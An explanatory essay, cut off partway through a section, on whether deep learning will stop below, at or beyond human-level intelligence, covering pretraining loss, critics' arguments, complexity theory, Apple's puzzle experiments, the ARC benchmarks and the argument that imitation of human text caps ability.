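# Will deep learning stop at the human level, and what follows if it does not?

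## What it would mean for AI to stop at the human level

Deep learning is a way of making software that learns its rules from examples by adjusting an enormous set of numbers. Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on deep learning, as does most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about how far the method can go, especially whether it can match or surpass human intelligence.

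The disagreement matters for AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Much of that field is concerned with systems that can outthink the people in charge of them. An obvious objection is that deep learning may never reach human intelligence, so no such system is coming. A common response is that the models will then be safer, which some people say to end the discussion and others say to reassure.

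A version of the exchange also appears in policy writing. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes 2024 as the year the industry apparently recognised that ever larger training runs had "hit a wall", and argues for attention to risks more urgent than extinction.

Whether deep learning has a ceiling, and where, is a separate question from what a ceiling, or the lack of one, would imply for safety. A person can get the first right and the second wrong. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) expects language models to fall short of the AI that would transform the world, but still answers "a million times no" when asked whether this would show the worry about AI to be mistaken. Whether he is right about that has to be tested separately. The first question is already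 hard to argue about, because "ceiling" and "human level" each cover several different claims, some of which only make sense to a reader who knows how these systems learn.

### How language models learn

A neural network uses many steps of simple arithmetic to turn input numbers, which stand for words or pixels, into output numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Training means comparing the output with the right one and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. "Deep" refers to the many layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. At each point in a text, a transformer computes how much every earlier word should count towards its prediction of the next one.

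In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained only to predict the next word. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model's weights start at random values. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula called the loss measures how bad the predictions were, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This process repeats over a very large collection of text.

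The loss is easy to work out by hand. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gave the four words these invented probabilities, each time seeing only the words before:

| Word | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
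| really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average of the last column, 3.05, is the pretraining loss on this sentence, also called log-perplexity. A confident correct guess adds almost nothing to the loss, because the log of 1 is 0, while a word the model gave a low probability adds a lot. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" from 1% to 4%, the loss drops to 2.70.

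Greene explains why many researchers describe the same thing as compression. With logs to base 2, the sum over the sentence is the number of bits needed to store the sentence for someone who has the model. Here that is about 18 bits, against 184 for the plain text at eight bits a character. Better predictions make the file smaller. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the seemingly varied techniques in AI are ways of using the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. The essay came with OpenAI's own loss figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, read these as showing that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

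Raschka points out that the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks. No point on the scale marks a human level. We can tell directly that a loss of 2.70 is better than one of 3.05, but nothing more.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Companies then put it through post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's ratings of how helpful an answer was, or from automatic checks, such as running code against tests. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software that connects the model to tools and files, lets it apply the knowledge to a job.

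The last piece is step-by-step reasoning. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in late 2024, many systems have produced long intermediate working before they answer. Using more computing power when answering then improves the answer, with no change to the weights. The reasoning also feeds back into training. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes how longer working produces more correct answers, which reinforcement learning needs.

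### What people mean by a ceiling

Because training has several stages, anyone who claims that AI has stopped improving needs to specify which stage they mean. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and prominent sceptics took this to mean that deep learning as a whole was reaching its limits. CFG objected at the time that pretraining was only one part of the process. It compared the situation to the car industry some fifteen years earlier, when the environmental gains from better combustion engines were slowing just as the first hybrids and electric cars reached the market.

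*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) examines open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one figure. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores still rose over time, at 52% of the speed of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, about half the progress would have remained if pretraining had stopped improving models. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if post-training and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve.

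The claim that a whole method has a limit is stronger than the claim that one stage does, and "the method" can mean different things. A commenter under Byrnes's post separates several claims that people tend to confuse, each of which leaves different possibilities open. One is that a bigger version of today's design will never reach general intelligence. Another is that no transformer will get there by learning to predict language, though one with other goals or other kinds of data might. A third is that no language model built on the transformer will get there, though a different architecture could.

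News coverage can overstate researchers' doubts about human-level AI. In spring 2025, Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up large language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence. Their opinion was about making one kind of system bigger, but the article's first sentence extends it to "current approaches to artificial intelligence" in general. A reader in a hurry could conclude that human-level AI is not coming at all.

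Byrnes thinks language models are unlikely to get all the way, but that ten or twenty years is enough time for people to invent and scale up techniques that do not exist yet. In his view, a limit on language models need not be a limit on AI as a field. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the general pattern with the airspeed record in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Propellers improved until they hit their limit, then jets took over and improved until they hit theirs. The record kept climbing through three or four such generations and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

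The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), writes that language models could stop improving because data, computing power or money runs short, or because transformers have some hard limit. Only the hard limit is a ceiling, meaning a level that a method cannot pass however much data, computing power or time it gets. The shortages produce a plateau, a period in which measured scores stop rising for any reason, and a plateau can end when somebody finds more money or a better source of data.

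Then there is pace. "Progress is slowing" and "progress will stop at level X" sound alike, and people slide from one to the other constantly. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) is a useful example because the mathematics is out in the open. It starts from data collected by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on their time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. Through those data it fits the S-shaped curve

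*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

where *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the model's release date, and σ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the climb is and when it happens. The constant γ is the ceiling, since σ never exceeds 1.

The analysis was mainly meant to find the inflection point, the date at which growth is fastest, and its text includes the caveat that it is "not clear that progress will plateau". Its claim is therefore about pace. But a curve of this shape is always steepest at half its final height, so using it to date the inflection point also sets a ceiling at twice that date's time horizon, even if the data show no sign of one. Alexander ranks the analysis first in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted a slowdown too early, because the next model released departed from the fitted curve. He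 accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that this doesn't help anyone predict when, or at what level.

Likewise, acceleration doesn't rule out a ceiling, since growth along an S-curve accelerates until the midpoint. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it traced to reasoning models. That counts against a slowdown as of this spring, but not against a later one.

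### Which humans, and at what

The term "human level" is ambiguous. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published arguments from a research group that studies AI forecasts, first defines it as performance comparable to that of humans. To make this precise, it then borrows the wording of a 2016 survey of experts, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That standard is much higher, and a system that outdid every scientist but couldn't fold laundry would not meet it. The Live Science article defines general intelligence in terms of learning as effectively as people do, rather than performing as well.

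The meaning of "human level" also depends on which people AI is compared with. A typical adult, a trained expert, the best person alive and a whole scientific community are very different standards. Alexander's older *Superintelligence FAQ* includes a slow scenario in which AI reaches the level of the average person in 2070 and Einstein's only in 2120. During the fifty years in between, whether AI had reached the human level would depend on which standard was used.

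A scientific community is further off still. No single physicist could have designed and built the Large Hadron Collider. But anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a model at once. Ten thousand copies of a model that works as well as one good engineer would fall somewhere between an engineer and an engineering profession, and there's no agreed scale for measuring where.

Even after we choose which people to compare a model with, it rarely has a single level. Human abilities tend to come together, so someone who can do graduate mathematics can almost certainly also follow a recipe and remember what happened yesterday. A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. A chess engine is the extreme case, and Byrnes used it in June 2026 to retract the word "plateau" from his own title. Stockfish, the leading engine, still gets stronger with each version. The 2026 release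 easily beats the one from 2024, which easily beats the one from 2023. But on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, Stockfish would score 50% every year, and someone who saw only the total would report that chess engines had stopped improving. Byrnes says he should have written that language models may keep getting better at some things while staying bad at other important things.

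Language models are much broader than Stockfish, but uneven in the same way. When step-by-step reasoning was new, Brookings saw the gains from it as confined to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers are clear enough for reinforcement learning to work. Such a model can outperform most experts in one subject and do worse than a typical adult in another, so whether it has reached the human level can only be answered for a particular task.

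Once we specify which people and tasks define the human level, there are three positions on where deep learning's progress ends. The first is that it ends below the human level. The second is that it ends around the human level, because deep learning learns from human data. The third is that progress has no reason to end there. AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit* introduces this position with the examples of bulldozers, which are stronger than any person, and airplanes, which are faster.

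## The case that deep learning will fall short of human intelligence

The researchers Gary Marcus, François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have made most of the public case that deep learning will stop below the human level. They disagree about what is missing. LeCun and Sutton blame language models rather than deep learning itself, although press coverage tends to group all four together.

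### Four accounts of what is missing

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks extract statistical patterns, whereas people learn abstract rules. AI Impacts lists eight arguments based on how current methods work, and cites Marcus for all eight. The best known concerns compositionality, the ability to understand a new combination from its parts. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog" without being taught it separately. Marcus has also long complained that neural networks are unreliable. A system that is usually right, but just as confident when it is wrong, is hard to use where mistakes are serious.

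In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's Claude. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge steered the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus also compares the event to Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which led to little else. His point about checking is a good one, but the chess comparison is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model.

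Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, allowing for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how hard it is to generalise from that practice. If two people play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to get there and the other a million, Chollet would call the quicker learner more intelligent. By that standard, a high exam score is weak evidence of intelligence in a model that has read every past exam. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from January, Chollet and his colleagues still held that models reason well only where their training covers the relevant knowledge.

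LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and ran Meta's AI research for years. He left to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1bn in its first round of funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A machine with such a model can predict the results of different actions and pick the one that ends well. LeCun says language models act without making any such prediction. In a talk in Seoul in October, he said that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

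He makes an exception for mathematics and programming because, according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he thinks reasoning in those fields more or less consists of manipulating symbols.

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, it has no goal that would make one answer better than another, and it doesn't learn from what happens to it once it is in use. Animals learn all the time from the results of their actions, and Sutton thinks any route to intelligence has to start with that kind of learning.

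AMI's replacement for language models is also a neural network, so LeCun's argument can't be an argument against deep learning. The joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns an abstract summary of a scene and predicts how the summary will change. LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand, which will predictably fall, but in an unpredictable direction. A model that has to get every pixel right uses computation trying to predict that direction, which is impossible.

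LeCun also does not expect machines to stop at the human level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proposes that the field aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. The paper argues that humans are specialists who seem general only to themselves. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a program that is easy to write.

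### How much data a person needs

By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words before the age of thirteen. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. Marcus's first complaint in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) was that deep learning needs large amounts of data. AI Impacts gives a version of this argument in which deep learning would need more data to reach human level than anyone can generate or collect.

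LeCun does a different sum, which Gamble reports. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as there is in all the text used to pretrain a large language model, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. He concludes that text provides too little information, and that machines should learn from video and other sensory data.

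These two arguments conflict. Counted in bytes, a child has had as much data as the model. The child learns from far less only if we count words, and that count leaves out vision. A byte of vision also carries much less new information than a byte of text, because most of what reaches the eye is the same as it was a moment ago. And people who are blind from birth grow up intelligent, which is hard to explain if visual data is what matters.

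A method that needs 100,000 times as much data is inefficient, but that inefficiency would stop its progress only if the data ran out.

### Cases unlike the training data

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built the best-known test of compositionality in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They trained networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes two walking steps. The training examples combined other verbs in many ways but showed "jump" only by itself. The networks then almost never obeyed commands such as "jump twice" correctly, though a person who knows "jump" and "twice" can do so straight away.

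Those were recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages. It then combined words in new languages about as well as human volunteers. So the right training can supply this ability, at least on a small scale, without a different kind of machine.

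Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Live Science that ordinary people can easily beat the supposedly superhuman programs at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained only to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading open program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, usually by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that looked safe and then capturing the ring, a danger that human experts can see coming. A strong amateur learned the trick and repeated it without a computer's help.

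This is good evidence for Marcus's argument about reliability, but it does little to show a ceiling on ability, because KataGo remained far stronger than any person in ordinary play.

### No learning while in use

When a company releases a model, the weights stop changing. The model can pick up a new rule during a conversation, because the earlier text is part of its input, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Sutton regards this as disqualifying. Continuing to train the model after release on whatever it encounters works badly, because new training tends to overwrite old skills.

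A subtler problem is that deep networks can get worse at learning as they are trained on new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the same as a network with no hidden layers. But when the team kept resetting a small share of the least useful units to random values, the networks went on learning. This is a modest addition to the standard algorithm, so Sutton's own experiments suggest that the problem can be fixed within deep learning.

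Developers have mostly worked around the problem so far. Their agents keep written notes, which the surrounding software feeds back to the model, and developers release a new model every few months. Whether this counts as learning on the job depends partly on the definition, but the ARC results below give some idea of how close it comes.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A more formal argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they need. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, say 100. A longer question requires more computation in each layer but adds no layers, so the model performs the same number of sequential steps to produce the next token, however long the question is.

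Theorists treat a transformer answering in one pass as a circuit of constant depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input and some gates can take a majority vote of their inputs. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that these transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of digits the model keeps for each value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is a generous allowance for real models.

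TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting, but transformers have difficulty with problems where each step depends on the last. One example starts with five cups in a row and a list of *n* instructions, each of which rearranges the cups. The task is to give the final order. On the standard assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the next class up, no transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length. A given transformer may succeed up to some length but must fail beyond it.

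Russell makes a similar objection. He told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, like a glorified lookup table.

However, models don't have to answer in one pass. When a model writes down an intermediate step, the step becomes input for the next pass, so the number of operations in sequence grows with the amount of writing. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024):

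| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more |
| About *n* | Also anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the class P: whatever an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the cups example, the model writes the new order after each instruction. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) and checked it by experiment. Shallow transformers did badly at this kind of task when they had to answer at once, but well when they could write out the steps.

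So the TC⁰ result doesn't limit models that reason in writing, as the leading ones now do. LeCun told Gamble that written reasoning is a very inefficient way to make a token predictor reason. He may be right, but an inefficient method can still work, at greater expense. The theorems do leave open whether training will find suitable weights, since they prove only that such weights exist.

### Apple's puzzles

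Apple ran the most widely discussed experiment on what models actually learn from training. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. A simulator checked every move.

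On the easiest puzzles, models without step-by-step reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but past a certain puzzle size every model scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt barely helped.

Alex Lawsen, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, soon posted a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed Claude as a co-author. Lawsen objected that the full list of moves for a big tower exceeds the models' limit on output length. Models did well at 15 disks when they could instead write a short program to print the moves. Lawsen also noticed that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, and that Apple had marked the models wrong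 for not finding one.

The complaint about river crossings is correct. The one about length explains less than it seems to, because the models were already failing at the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose solution takes about 10,000 tokens to write out, and they had about 64,000. Small errors are a likelier cause. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves, and at 99% the chance is about one in 30,000.

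Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). With the impossible river crossings removed, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of people, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used separate calls to a small model for each move and chose among its repeated answers by vote.

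That system was given the procedure, so it isn't evidence that models can plan. But it shows that the collapse comes from the difficulty of carrying out many steps without error, and that ordinary engineering can get around this. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

### The ARC puzzles, from 2019 to 2026

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test more directly for what he thinks deep learning lacks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

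The first version, from 2019, remained unsolved for five years. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, the product of a much larger effort, scored about 5%. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released a harder version of the ARC benchmark in March 2025. That year 1,455 teams entered its competition, where systems have to run offline on limited hardware, and *ARC Prize 2025* gives the best score as 24%. By December a start-up called Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) put that score well above human performance. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in the next year's competition, with four teams above the 85% required for the grand prize.

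ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means matching them on every level of every game.

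Models began terribly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers the foundation's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. Here is what followed, on games that the foundation doesn't publish:

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
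| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The software around the model explains the gap between the last two columns. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, so it loses the rest of its earlier reasoning, which can look like an inability to learn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the July failure to this loss. When the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it as it grew long, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

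ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Those rules are a world model in LeCun's sense. LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, which is false in these games. He could fairly reply that playing a grid game with tidy rules is still symbol manipulation and acting in a kitchen isn't, but that would be a much narrower claim than the one he makes on stage.

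Chollet has a better defence, which is that counting actions within a game leaves out the enormous training that came before. Under his definition, that training should count against the model. ARC Prize likewise defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. There is some evidence of how networks do without that training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It scored 44% on the first ARC and 7% on the second. Faisal mentions another small model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the second. So deep learning can solve some of these puzzles with very little data, though far fewer than the large models can. Vakde's network also trains during the test, on the examples in the puzzles it has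 to solve, so its weights aren't frozen in the way Sutton objects to.

The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Most people don't invent much, so they may find the new test hard as well. If they do, a low score will no longer show that a model is below the human level.

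### What the 76% were asked

In a survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, 76% of 475 researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The panel published its report in March 2025. Live Science took "current AI approaches" to mean large language models.

A researcher who expected human-level AI by 2030, from a neural network plus one good new idea, could also have answered "unlikely." The question set no date, and it didn't cover whether deep learning would be part of the eventual solution or whether AI would pass human experts in particular fields. It also didn't define "current." Reasoning models were about six months old when the report came out, so someone who considered them a new approach could have said "unlikely" and still expected them to reach human level.

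The survey is decent evidence that in early 2025 most researchers didn't believe size alone would be enough. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities. Another headline result, that 79% thought perceptions of AI's abilities don't match reality, doesn't show whether those abilities are overestimated or underestimated.

### How the predictions have done

Some of these arguments have plainly failed. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. According to Live Science, some respondents to the AAAI survey took it as a sign of trouble that GPT-5 had not appeared. OpenAI released it in August 2025. AI Impacts cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the statistician Michael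 Jordan for the lack of progress on old problems. Its examples are open-ended question answering and skilled use of a robot arm, and only the robot arm still looks like a good one.

Chollet's record is better than the ARC scores suggest. He argued in 2024 that making language models bigger would not solve ARC. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without step-by-step reasoning, scored about 10% on the original version, well behind o3. So he was right about size, but if his argument is read to mean that language models would never solve ARC, it was wrong within months.

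Marcus can also claim a correct prediction. He said in 2024 that methods based on automatic checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and he cites the Riemann proof in support. LeCun's point about cars also stands, though driverless taxis already carry passengers in limited areas of some cities.

In 2022, Marcus offered a $100,000 bet, still open, that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029: follow a film, follow a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. His prediction about cooking looks safest, but he seems likely to be wrong about the proofs, since Claude can now help produce a new computer-checkable proof in Lean.

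Other predictions are too vague to score. The Financial News (2025) quotes LeCun as saying in October 2025 that language models will be obsolete within five years. That prediction has a date, but if the systems of 2030 combine a language model with a world model, both sides will say they were right. He also told his audience at Brown that in five years we might, at the very best, be convinced we are on a good path, which is hard to imagine disproving. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that general intelligence still needs new ideas, but any system that achieves it will include some. "Deep learning is hitting a wall", the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus, gives neither a measure nor a date.

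*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, makes a prediction precise enough to test. It defines deep learning as the use of a simple algorithm to update at least millions of randomly initialised parameters in largely uniform layers. It predicts that such systems will not be enough to create a superintelligence. In a stronger version, it predicts that the first superintelligence will not contain any deep learning at all, so even one deep-learning layer for processing images would refute it. The drawback is that the post sets the bar for superintelligence high, at feats like building a shell of solar collectors around the sun. A commenter replied that predictions about the point of no return would be more useful for making decisions, and that AI could probably reach that point with much less capability.

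## The case that learning from human data caps a model at human level

Some people expect AI to reach human ability and then stop, because people wrote nearly everything that language models learn from. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short post on LessWrong, sets out the reasoning before rejecting it. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears nowhere in the training text, and a model can predict that text well without knowing it. The same goes for proofs of theorems that nobody can prove. *The ‘Hapsburg AI’ effect*, in Tom's Guide, gives the popular version by asking whether a system that learns from human knowledge can ever surpass us.

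Serious researchers also hold a version of this view. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Sutton argued that learning from human data has reached its limit and cannot produce new knowledge, according to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. He had made a similar case the year before with David Silver, who then led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. They thought the knowledge extracted from human data was "rapidly approaching a limit", as Crouse (2025) reported in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn beyond that limit. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has invested in the company, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its value at $5 billion.

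Silver and Sutton think that imitation, meaning training a model to reproduce what people did or wrote, stops at the human level. They don't think this limit applies to deep learning in general.

### What a perfect predictor of human text would do

The argument has a mathematical core. Take one point in a text. Let *p*(*y*) be the share of human writers who would continue with the word *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the model gives that word. The average loss, which information theorists call cross-entropy, is

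*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*)

Adding and subtracting Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) splits it in two:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) + Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

The first sum is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the writers are and can't be changed by training. The second is the divergence between text and model, which is never below zero because log *x* is never more than *x* − 1. It equals zero only when *q* matches *p* for every word, so the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the distribution of human text exactly.

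Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, including its mistakes. Suppose 70% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives those same probabilities has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives 99% to Canberra, the correct answer, has a higher loss of 1.39. Pretraining would therefore push the second model towards giving Sydney a probability of 30%.

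So far this is just algebra. The step that needs defending is the next one, from "the model matches the text" to "the model is no abler than the people who wrote it". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out conditions under which the step is valid. Imagine *k* writers who all answer the same questions, with a randomly chosen writer answering each one. The perfect imitator's answers are then an even mixture of theirs, so its expected score *R* is the average of their scores:

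*R*(model) = [*R*(writer 1) + … + *R*(writer *k*)] / *k* ≤ *R*(best writer)

If a model averages what human writers produce, it can't do better than the best of them, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. This limit is lower than most people who believe in a human ceiling have in mind, since the model would perform like the average writer rather than the best one.

The proof assumes that every writer is equally likely to answer every question, that the model samples its answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, and that the writers, like the model, have no information beyond the question. None of these assumptions holds for real language models.

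### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

A chemist who writes "yield: 62%" has weighed the product. A model predicting that number has only the description of the method, so it can lower its loss by working out more of the chemistry. No reader could have confidently predicted the figure, or the chemist would not have needed to run the experiment. The distribution of text, *p*, therefore depends on the world as well as the writers, and matching it perfectly would take more knowledge than any writer had.

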